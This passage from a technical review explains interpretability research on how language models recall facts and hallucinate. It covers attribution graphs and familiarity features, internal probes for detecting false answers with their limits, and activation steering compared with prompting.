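The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation, and the second is the number of active features multiplied by a weight, λ. A larger λ leads to fewer active features but a less accurate rebuilt activation. Researchers don't specify in advance which concepts the network should find. They name each feature afterwards by reading texts that activate it, and these names can be misleading.

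A list of active features doesn't show how one leads to another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced these connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic. They built a replacement model in which 30 million learned features replace the neurons in the MLP layers. Because this copy is imperfect, they added "error nodes" that make up the difference on each prompt but have no interpretation. An attribution graph then shows which features influenced which others in producing one output token. The researchers removed minor connections and manually grouped related features.

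The introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model answers "Austin". The model could have memorised a similar sentence, or it could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then found the capital of Texas. The graph contained the two-step route. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin".

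A graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it by changing features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote naming a capital made the model answer with words that were not capitals. In the most direct test, they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

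The swap is good evidence that a representation of the state helps determine the answer. But the same graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so "the model worked out the state first" is a true but incomplete account of the Dallas answer. Lindsey and colleagues found several routes working in parallel on almost every prompt they examined. When the model named Michael Jordan's sport, for instance, one route depended on Jordan and another promoted the names of sports in general.

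The method also leaves attention mostly unexplained. The replacement model copies the original model's attention patterns and holds them fixed, so a graph cannot show why a head attended to one word rather than another. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies went into more depth on single-step recall, where attention heads often select the answer.

### Familiar names and invented answers

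A model should indicate when it has no information about a subject, and researchers have found features that seem to help determine whether it does so. Ferrando and colleagues tested two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. They gave each sparse autoencoder feature a separation score, the difference between how often it was active on known and unknown subjects. A feature active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. To find features that were not specific to one type of subject, they ranked features by their lowest score across the four types.

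The best features were in the middle layers. One responded to the real titles "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to the made-up titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". As a further check, the researchers tried 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-name features were active more often on these titles, and the known-name features less often.

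Ferrando and colleagues then steered the model, which means altering its activations while it is answering. They added a multiple of a feature's direction d to the activation x:

x_new = x + αd

Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the 2-billion-weight Gemma refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown subjects, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature slightly reduced refusals, and in one example the model invented an answer about a player who does not exist. The additions were around twice the size of the activation itself, so they might have pushed the model into a state it never reaches in normal use. In a second experiment, which is less open to that objection, the researchers changed the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-name direction, and refusals dropped sharply. The effects were weaker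 in the 9-billion-weight Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The features also connect to the recall pathway. In Gemma 2, as in the older GPT models, later attention heads extract attributes from the subject's name, and these heads attend more to the names of known subjects. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced this attention even for known subjects. The smaller Gemma's activations distinguished known subjects from unknown ones, but when Ferrando and colleagues asked whether it was sure it knew an unknown subject, its answer leaned towards "yes".

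Lindsey and colleagues found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced more of its connections. In any conversation with a user, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. For an unfamiliar name, such as Michael Batkin, they stay active, and the model replies that it can't say which sport he plays. For Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers activated the familiar-name and known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

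This mechanism can fail even when researchers do not interfere with it. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them strongly enough, the model refused to answer. They think the model recognised Karpathy's name, and that this switched off the refusal even though the model could not name one of his papers.

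The circuit is probably incomplete. Activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have interesting effects. A familiar-name feature also signals only familiarity with the subject, and a model can be familiar with a person but have no information about the particular fact a user asks for, such as their birthplace.

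### Two places where recall can fail

The early recall studies examined correct answers. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for the step where recall fails when a model answers incorrectly. They gave about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank facts to Llama-2, Pythia and GPT-J, each with 6 to 7 billion weights, and used the logit lens to check whether the correct answer appeared as the model processed the subject.

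If the correct word never ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary in any MLP layer's output at the subject's name, they classed the mistake as an enrichment error, meaning the model had not retrieved enough about the subject. If the word did reach the top 1% but the model gave another answer, they classed the mistake as an extraction error, meaning the later attention heads had failed to select the word.

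| | Llama-2 | Pythia | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer accuracy | 49.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Enrichment errors, share of all errors | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| Extraction errors, share of all errors | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

By this measure, Llama-2 had retrieved something about the correct answer for nearly 20,000 of the 25,478 questions it got wrong. But the standard is generous. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so a word ranked 300th would count as retrieved. A stricter cut-off would reclassify some extraction errors as enrichment errors. Yu and colleagues also caution that the logit lens is only approximate, particularly in early layers, where enrichment takes place.

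They therefore checked the division between enrichment and extraction errors by intervening on the model. They added noise to the subject's name and kept the cases in which the noise made the model prefer the correct answer. Then they copied single activations from the original, mistaken run into the corrected one to see which affected the mistake. The influential activations came mostly from lower MLP layers at the subject's name for enrichment errors, and mostly from upper attention heads just before the answer for extraction errors. This agrees with the logit lens results and makes it less likely that the two types are just a product of the cut-off.

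The two kinds of error also differ in ways that don't depend on locating them in a layer. In extraction errors, the subject's input representation was more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the right one (1.69 against 1.17). In enrichment errors, both associations were weaker (0.81 and 0.47). Average entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible words, was 4.54 for enrichment errors and 4.76 for extraction errors. These figures indicate that the model was more certain when it made enrichment errors, although the paper's text describes it as less certain. On those figures, the model's uncertainty would be a poor way to tell the two kinds of error apart.

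More information about the subject could help repair an enrichment error, but repairing an extraction error requires better selection from what the model has already retrieved.

### Correct answers without recall

The studies of correct answers assumed that a model has recalled any fact it gets right. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025) questioned this in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*. As with Aiko Tanaka, a model might complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" only because the name sounds Swedish. The researchers examined the 1,209 correctly completed facts behind the main conclusions about GPT-2 XL and judged that 510 probably relied on such shortcuts. They also judged 365 unlikely to have been memorised, because their subjects were too obscure.

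They then built separate sets of examples for each model they studied:

- Exact recall: the answer is correct and stays stable when the question is reworded, the subject is popular enough for the model to have memorised the fact, and no obvious shortcut leads to the answer.
- Heuristics: the subject is an invented person, so there is no fact to recall, but the model gives a stable answer that matches a known shortcut, such as the origin of the name.
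- Guesswork: the answer is of the right type, for example a city, but appears for only one wording of the question.
- Generic text: the model continues an ordinary sentence in which no fact is missing.

When Saynova and colleagues applied causal tracing to each set, only exact recall produced the clear peak in the middle MLP layers at the subject's name. For guesswork and generic text, late layers at the last position had the largest effect, and for heuristics no single position stood out. They also repeated the attention-blocking experiment on GPT-2 XL. The table shows roughly how much the answer's probability fell.

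| Type of completion | Subject's name blocked | Other words blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | 80% | 15% to 45% |
| Guesswork | 40% | 50% |
| Heuristics | little or none | 20% |
| Generic text | 7% | 50% |

Two things could explain the result for heuristics, which looks odd because a guess based on a surname has to use the surname. The set includes answers prompted by the wording alone, such as "London" after "was born in". Blocking also removes only the direct route from the name to the last position, so information about the name could still reach it through the words in between.

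Saynova and colleagues then mixed examples of exact recall, heuristics and guesswork in roughly equal parts. The average again showed the peak associated with recall, although 67% of the examples were not recall. They do not claim that the earlier results came from such a mixture, but their experiment shows that an average over correct answers can look like evidence of recall even when the model produced most of them in other ways.

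It may be possible to tell which of the four types an individual answer belongs to. A small network trained on causal tracing results did so correctly in 72% to 78% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. This may overstate how well it would do in practice, because the heuristics examples all use invented names and the recall examples all use well-known subjects. The network could be detecting whether the name is familiar, a signal that Ferrando and colleagues also found in activations. A harder test would use famous people whose birthplaces the model has to guess. The method also takes a lot of computation. Tracing three positions through the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL requires 144 repaired runs for one answer, even with a single sample of noise.

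The claim "the model knows that Tanaka was born in Japan" is therefore hard to support. A correct answer is not enough, and neither is finding "Japan" among the associations at her name, because Llama-2 often had the right word there and still answered wrongly. An active known-name feature is also insufficient, since in Karpathy's case it led to an invented answer. The evidence would be better if the model gave the same answer when the question was reworded, for a person whose surname suggests the wrong country, and if changing the activations at the person's name changed the answer as predicted. Even that would show only how the model produced its answer, since a model can recall a false statement from its training data in the same way as a true one.

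### Longer questions and larger models

Most of these findings concern one-word answers to short English sentences that begin with the subject. The models studied in the detailed results above have between 1.5 and 13 billion weights, apart from Claude 3.5 Haiku (October 2024). It is still an open question whether much larger models recall facts in the same way.

Some of Lindsey and colleagues' examples are closer to the questions people ask. In one, they described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which other symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances. The prompt did not name pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features representing it were active inside the model. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite,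 which fits the gallbladder and bile-duct disorders it had also represented. In another case, the model sensibly suggested asking a tired, breathless man about chest pain, but the graph did not show whether it had compared the possible diagnoses.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even then the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model is doing. The examples are therefore good evidence that a mechanism exists, but not of how often the model uses it.

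Long answers are hard to trace in full because each graph explains only one token. Lindsey and colleagues say the overall picture of a graph usually becomes clear within one to two hours, not counting follow-up experiments. At that rate, a 300-token answer would take 300 to 600 hours, so an investigator has to choose a few important words. They also say that once an investigator has formed a hypothesis from a graph, simpler tools such as probes may be enough to test it.

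## Can signals inside a model show that its answer is false?

Tracing a single word of an answer through an attribution graph takes an hour or more. A probe can score that word while the model is writing it, because it only multiplies the model's activations by a fixed list of weights and adds up the results. The score may help a reader spot a wrong word, but it doesn't explain how the model arrived at that word.

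### Training a probe

Researchers train a probe on answers they already know to be right or wrong. The steps below follow the method in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) and add a threshold for turning scores into verdicts.

1. Collect questions with known answers, such as "What is the capital of Connecticut?", and let the model answer each one freely.
2. Compare each answer with the known one and label it y = 1 if it is correct and y = 0 if it is wrong. Leave out questions the model refuses to answer.
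3. For each answer, store the activation h at one layer and one token position.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the labels from the stored activations.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for other layers and positions, and keep the combination that works best on a separate set of questions.
6. Choose a threshold, for example the score below which 10% of the correct answers in that separate set fall.
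7. Test the probe on new questions that played no part in the earlier steps.

The logistic regression in step 4 calculates the probability that an answer is correct:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w contains one weight for each number in the activation, b is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to minimise the average of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

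For instance, if w·h + b is 1.5, p is 0.82. The penalty is then 0.20 if the answer is correct and 1.70 if it is wrong. The language model's own weights stay the same throughout.

How well a probe detects wrong answers depends heavily on which token it is applied to. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. Orgad and colleagues compared several positions in Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA. The probe's AUROC was 0.71 at the last token the model wrote, but 0.85 at the last token of the exact answer. It was already 0.76 at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. Since there is no answer to assess at that point, the probe must be measuring how likely the model is to get the question right.

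### Early probes for truth

Probes are older than today's language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces their popularity to studies from 2015 onwards that looked for properties such as word class and sentence length in a network's activations.

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues searched for a truth direction without using labels, by requiring that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one. The next year Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier on labelled statements. According to *Detection Without Correction* (2026), their classifier distinguished true statements from false ones more accurately than the model's output probabilities did. Also in 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark described the difference between true and false statements as linear in several model families, meaning that a flat boundary can separate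 the two groups of activations. All three studies gave models ready-made text to read, while more recent studies test whether probes can find errors in text that models write themselves.

### Short answers

Orgad and colleagues compared probes with two methods that don't use activations, on ten datasets and four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. One method takes the lowest score the model gave to any token of its answer. The other, P(True), shows the model its answer, asks whether it is true, and records the probability that the model replies "True". The table gives the AUROC for two of the models on trivia, mathematics and Winobias, a set of sentences about pronouns and gender stereotypes.

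| | Lowest token score | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, trivia | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Mistral, mathematics | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Mistral, Winobias | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3, trivia | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3, mathematics | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3, Winobias | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.93 |

The probe scored highest in every row, but it led by only 0.04 for Llama 3 on trivia, the row closest to ordinary fact-finding. These figures also come from comparing answers to different questions, so a probe could score well by detecting hard questions, even if it couldn't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

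Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, removed that possibility by comparing answers to the same question. They asked three models about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. Another language model marked the answers, and the researchers added the correct one if it had never come up. For each question they calculated

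K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer)

The probe's average K was higher than that of every output-based method, for all three models and all four types of question. Its average advantage over the best of these methods was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 to 57% for Gemma 2. In 9% of the questions, the probe scored the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

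One example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Gemma 2 usually answered "BMW".

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
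| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

The probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones, so its K is 8/8, compared with 5/8 for P(True). But the probe gives "Volvo" a score of only 0.08, and a threshold of 0.5 would reject every answer in the table. For a user who sees only one answer and its score, the probe is therefore less useful than its perfect ranking suggests.

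The probe also had an advantage in this comparison because researchers trained it on about 2,000 labelled questions of the same four types, whereas the output-based methods had no training. That training may account for some of the 40%.

### Invented details in long answers

People often ask for answers several paragraphs long, which can mix real and invented details. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find the invented ones. They focused on entities, such as names, dates and citations, because these have clear boundaries in the text and a web search can often confirm them.

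The researchers prompted models for long answers with many specific details. Claude 4 Sonnet, a commercial model with web search, then marked each entity as supported, unsupported or impossible to verify. The probe uses the same formula as before but scores each token by how likely it is to belong to an invented entity. An entity's score is its highest token score, because only part of it may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002".

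The table shows results on the main set of long answers. The two right-hand columns give the share of invented entities a detector catches when it wrongly flags 10% of the real ones.

| | AUROC, Llama 8B | AUROC, Llama 70B | Caught, 8B | Caught, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 | 0.71 | 27% | 39% |
| Plain probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 59% | 65% |
| Probe with adapters | 0.89 | 0.90 | 68% | 72% |

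Adapters are small trainable additions to the language model's weights. They improve detection but also change the model that the probe is monitoring, so Obeso and colleagues had to add a penalty to training to keep the model's behaviour close to the original. The plain probe, which does not change the model, did about as well on medical questions from a dataset not used in its training, with an AUROC of 0.86 for the smaller model and 0.87 for the larger.

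Errors in the labels make all of these figures less certain. A human checker agreed with Claude's labels for 84% of 50 entities. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, Claude found 81% of them but also wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged entities as errors. The researchers also counted an entity as invented when Claude could not determine whether it was, so the probe may have partly learned to flag obscure details.

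Later studies report similar performance. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) used the same kind of long answers with Qwen2.5-7B, and its plain probe caught 69% of errors at a 10% false-alarm rate. The paper gives identical figures for AUROC and accuracy, so one of them may be a misprint. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) tested three models that store their weights at reduced precision to save memory. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and beat methods that compare several sampled answers. A small neural network scored at most 0.01 higher than logistic regression. On another dataset every probe scored at least 0.997, possibly because the false answers in it have a recognisable style.

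### Probes and black-box methods

Most people who use a commercial model can't see its activations, so they can only apply black-box methods. The best known is semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. It samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where p(c) is the share of the probability in group c. If seven of ten equally weighted answers place Aiko Tanaka's birth in Japan and three place it in Brazil, H is 0.61. If all ten name Japan, H is 0. A high value is a warning that the answer may be wrong.

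Yona and colleagues cite an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy over 30 combinations of models and tasks. Obeso and colleagues found that semantic entropy did much worse than probes on long answers, but that entropy measures sometimes did slightly better than the plain probe on short ones. With the smaller Llama, the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which requires no extra samples, had an AUROC of 0.94 on TriviaQA, against 0.92 for the plain probe, and semantic entropy was marginally ahead of the probe on mathematics problems. One likely reason for the difference is that a long answer can continue in many acceptable ways, so a wide spread of probabilities need not mean that a fact is in doubt.

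Asking a model to state its confidence is even simpler. Gekhman and colleagues tried several numerical scales but dropped this method because it performed poorly on their questions. Using the probability that the model assigned to "True" worked substantially better.

Sampling ten answers takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating one, while a probe adds almost none. But the probe first needs thousands of labelled answers, and labelling long answers with web searches is expensive.

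Black-box methods based on uncertainty miss errors that a model makes confidently. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such errors by selecting questions that a model consistently got right, then asking them again in a slightly different setting. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In another, a character called Bob only needs to pass a test. Some answers became wrong, and the researchers measured the model's certainty in three ways, including semantic entropy.

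The researchers set the certainty threshold where it best separated right answers from wrong ones, but between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers in their main results were still above it. The same questions produced these confident errors in both settings more often than chance would predict. For Llama on TriviaQA, the two sets of confident errors overlapped by 27%, compared with 4% for randomly chosen errors. Mistral was more confident in its errors after further training to follow instructions. About a fifth of the base model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-trained version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

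The researchers chose the prompts to provoke errors, so the percentages don't measure how common confident errors are in ordinary use. All three measures come from the model's outputs. A probe might catch some of the errors they miss, provided it detects something other than the model's uncertainty.

### Truth or familiarity

The most serious objection to probes is that they may detect how familiar a subject is to the model rather than whether the answer is true. Familiarity often goes with correctness, since models are more accurate about famous people than about obscure ones. Researchers have found features for known and unknown names in Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which shows that these models represent familiarity.

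Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* by dividing errors into two kinds. An unassociated hallucination is a wrong answer with no particular link to the subject. For example, a model that has no information about Brenda Johnston may say that she was born in Portland. An associated hallucination draws on a link the model has learned. It may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often appear together.

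To sort real errors this way, the researchers blocked attention from the subject's name to the last position and measured how much the model's output changed. They counted an error as associated if the output changed more than the average for correct answers. Llama 3 8B answered 3,506 of 12,293 questions correctly and made 7,381 unassociated and 1,406 associated errors. The researchers then tested how well several detectors separated each kind of error from correct answers, and the table gives each detector's AUROC.

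| | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The bottom row is the strongest evidence against the probes' usefulness. Counting page views detects unassociated errors almost as well as a probe does, and it requires no access to the model. For associated errors, which use the same recall pathway as correct answers, the probes do better than guessing but not well enough to rely on.

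This difficulty comes partly from the definition, which selects errors that depend on the subject's name about as much as correct answers do. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their attention measurements unsurprising. But they did not use the activations at the subject's name or at the last position to sort the errors, and those activations also resembled the ones for correct answers.

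Associated errors made up 16% of all errors in this set, but about 29% of errors about the most popular subjects. People probably ask about popular subjects more often, so the share in ordinary use could be higher than 16%.

Orgad and colleagues found a similar pattern when they sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained probes to predict how those answers would vary. The probes' AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for identifying questions on which a model gave many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for those on which it kept repeating the same wrong answer.

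Familiarity with the subject can't be the whole explanation. All the answers about the Volvo B58 concern the same bus, so a probe that measured only how familiar the bus was would give them equal scores. The probe could still be measuring how strongly the model associates the bus with each company. Obeso and colleagues' probes also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems, which involve no named subject, and this suggests that the probes respond to more than invented names. But the researchers say that their method is weak on false relations between real entities, and "Obama was born in Chicago" is an error of that kind.

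A probe may combine several signals. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) blocked the flow of information from a question's key words in models with 1 to 70 billion weights and examined how the probe's predictions changed. It concluded that some of the signal comes from the question and some from the answer itself. The second source could explain why probes can check other models' writing. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe's AUROC usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04 when its model read text written by another model. The reading model's activations can't contain a record of how that text was produced, because a different model wrote it.

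In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argue that finding truth with a probe faces conceptual as well as empirical obstacles. Training rewards any direction that separates the true statements from the false ones. Suppose that every true statement in the training set is widely believed and every false one is not. "True" and "widely believed" then fit the labels equally well, and researchers can't tell from a perfect score on similar statements which of them the probe has found. They can rule out particular alternatives, in this case by including widely believed falsehoods and little-known truths, but there is always another property that matches the labels.

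### Transfer to new tasks

A probe that detects truth in general should keep working when the task changes. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of their ten datasets and tested it on all the others. Their scoring was generous because it also counted a reversed signal as a success. For example, a probe with an AUROC of 0.3, which scores wrong answers above right ones, was given 0.7. Most results were above 0.5, but the researchers found that the probes did little better than the output scores alone.

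Probes transferred fairly well only between tasks that require similar skills, such as from one set of fact questions to another or between tests of common sense. This helps a developer who only wants to monitor factual answers, but the length of the answers still matters. When tested on long answers, probes that Obeso and colleagues trained on short answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long ones. When tested on short answers, probes trained on long answers had an AUROC less than 0.05 lower than probes trained on short ones.

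Training probes on a wider range of examples may solve part of the problem. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four but did poorly on sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A single probe trained on every type, including sycophantic lies, performed about as well as the best specialised ones. But such a probe still covers only the kinds of falsehood its developers thought to include.

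### Sparse autoencoders as detectors

A plain probe's weights are several thousand numbers that a reader can't interpret. Sparse autoencoder features come with descriptions, so a probe built from them could in principle show why it flagged an answer. Researchers also hoped that such a probe would be more accurate when labelled examples were scarce, since each feature is supposed to represent one concept.

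In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested that hope on 113 datasets. The tasks ranged from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another, so the results are evidence about probes in general more than about factual errors. For each task, the researchers trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes, and compared it with five ordinary methods trained directly on the model's activations.

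The researchers imagined a practitioner who picks the method with the best validation score for each task, which avoids choosing winners in hindsight. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose the sparse autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on new data was slightly worse than without that option. Having the option also didn't help when there were few examples or one class was rare. In direct comparisons, ordinary logistic regression did better on average than the sparse autoencoder probe when some labels were wrong or the test data differed from the training data.

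The labels in such datasets may not match the concepts a language model uses. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem by using artificial activations built from known features. Logistic regression reached an F1 score of 0.974, while the best sparse autoencoder reached about 0.88. F1 combines the share of cases a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. The gap therefore seems to come from the autoencoders and not from noisy labels.

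The readable descriptions had some use. Kantamneni and colleagues asked a language model to discard features that looked irrelevant, which improved AUROC on changed data by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another. But they found that plain probes could also reveal faulty labels and misleading patterns in the data.

The detectors that currently work best explain the least about why an answer is wrong. A low score for "Hartford" doesn't show whether the model lacked the information, retrieved it and then selected another city, or mixed up two states. Finding a direction that detects errors also doesn't provide a way to correct them. *Detection Without Correction* reports that the steering method it tested failed to fix the errors its probes detected.

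### Flagging 1,000 claims

Suppose a model makes 1,000 factual claims, of which 100 are false, and a probe catches 70% of the false claims and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. These rates are close to what Obeso and colleagues achieved on long answers.

| | False claims | True claims | Total | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 90 | 160 | 44% |
| Not flagged | 30 | 810 | 840 | 3.6% |
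| All claims | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

The model still makes 100 errors, but a reader who relies only on unflagged claims faces an error rate of 3.6% instead of 10%. That reader also doubts 90 claims that are true. More than half of the flags are false alarms, so a flag justifies checking a claim but not rejecting it. Checking all 160 flagged claims would find 70% of the errors with 16% of the work of checking everything.

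These proportions depend on how often the model is wrong. If only 20 of the 1,000 claims were false, the same probe would flag 14 of them along with 98 true ones, so seven out of eight flags would be false alarms. As models make fewer errors, a probe has to become more selective to keep the same share of its flags correct.

The 30 errors that get through are also unlikely to be a random sample. If Cheang and colleagues are right, many will be associated errors about well-known subjects. Readers may find these especially believable because the wrong answer is related to the subject.

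A developer could have the model withhold doubtful answers instead of flagging them, but users would then lose some correct answers too. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that is wrong 25% of the time and withholds answers until its error rate falls to 5%. With an AUROC of 0.71, it withholds 52% of its correct answers, and with 0.85, about 28%. It withholds less than 5% of them only when the AUROC reaches 0.95, which they consider far beyond any method reported for questions that demand a lot of knowledge. Obeso and colleagues reached 0.98 on TriviaQA with a probe that used adapters, but Yona and colleagues are mainly concerned with much rarer facts.

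On a harder set of short questions, Obeso and colleagues stopped the model whenever the probe's score for a token passed a threshold. Without the probe, Llama 70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. The probe raised that share, but reducing errors meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers. Obeso and colleagues consider that loss too large for practical use.

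## Can internal knowledge be used to make answers more accurate?

Withholding doubtful answers removes some errors but doesn't correct them. If a model's activations indicate that its answer is wrong, a developer would rather use that information to improve the answer. Researchers have tried three ways to do this: altering activations while the model runs, editing its weights, and training it with probe scores as a reward.

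### Comparison with simpler methods

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad and colleagues propose a test for such attempts. They call interpretability research actionable if its insights guide actions towards a goal outside interpretability, such as fewer errors, and people would not have taken those actions without the insights.

Developers can already change a model's behaviour without knowing its internals, by prompting it (writing better instructions) or fine-tuning it (training it further on examples). Orgad and colleagues complain that researchers often compare interpretability methods only with one another, and want them to measure the advantage over prompting and fine-tuning instead. They concede that many lines of research lack decisive evidence of this advantage. They also ask whether a method works on other models and leaves unrelated abilities intact.

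Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly. Altering its activations raises accuracy to 68%, but telling the model to check each fact raises it to 70%. The alteration fails the test even though it improves accuracy, because the prompt is easier to use and improves accuracy more. If using both raised accuracy to 75%, the alteration would pass, because it would add five points for a developer who already used the prompt.

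### Steering

Steering, which Ferrando and colleagues used to make Gemma 2 refuse questions, adds a direction v to an activation h with strength α:

h′ = h + αv

Researchers can find a direction for truth by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones, using the weights of a trained probe, or taking a feature from a sparse autoencoder.

In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues applied the idea to truthfulness with a method they called inference-time intervention. They shifted activations along directions associated with truthful answers, and the models they tested answered truthfully more often. This result raised the hope that a direction used to detect falsehoods could also be used to correct them.

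Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested both detection and steering on two sizes of Gemma 2, using 500 concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Each method that needed training got up to 144 examples per concept, half of them containing the concept. To test detection, the researchers measured how well a method recognised new text about the concept. To test steering, they gave the model ordinary instructions and tried to make it include the concept in its answers.

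Another language model rated each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (r) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean

S = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

with S = 0 if any rating is 0. An answer that praises the bridge in every sentence but ignores the user's question therefore scores nothing. For the steering methods, the researchers tried 14 strengths, chose the best one for each concept on half of the instructions, and calculated the score on the other half. The table shows averages over both models.

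| | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Fine-tuning with adapters (LoRA) | not tested | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Difference between averages | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |

Prompting was the best way to change the answers. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues designed to learn detection and steering together, came closest among the steering methods. It was competitive with prompting on the smaller Gemma model, but only prompting improved greatly on the larger one.

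The probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. Similarly, using labelled examples to choose sparse autoencoder features raised the detection score from 0.70 to 0.92 but made steering slightly worse.

A simplified case shows how this can happen. Imagine that an activation consists of two numbers, both of which are higher when a statement is true. The first is less noisy, so the probe relies on it, but later layers use only the second to choose the answer. Adding to the first number therefore raises the probe's score without changing the answer.

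Increasing the strength, α, doesn't solve the problem. Wu and colleagues found that doing so always made answers less relevant to the instruction. They cite Usha Bhalla and colleagues, among others, for the same trade-off between controlling a model and preserving its abilities.

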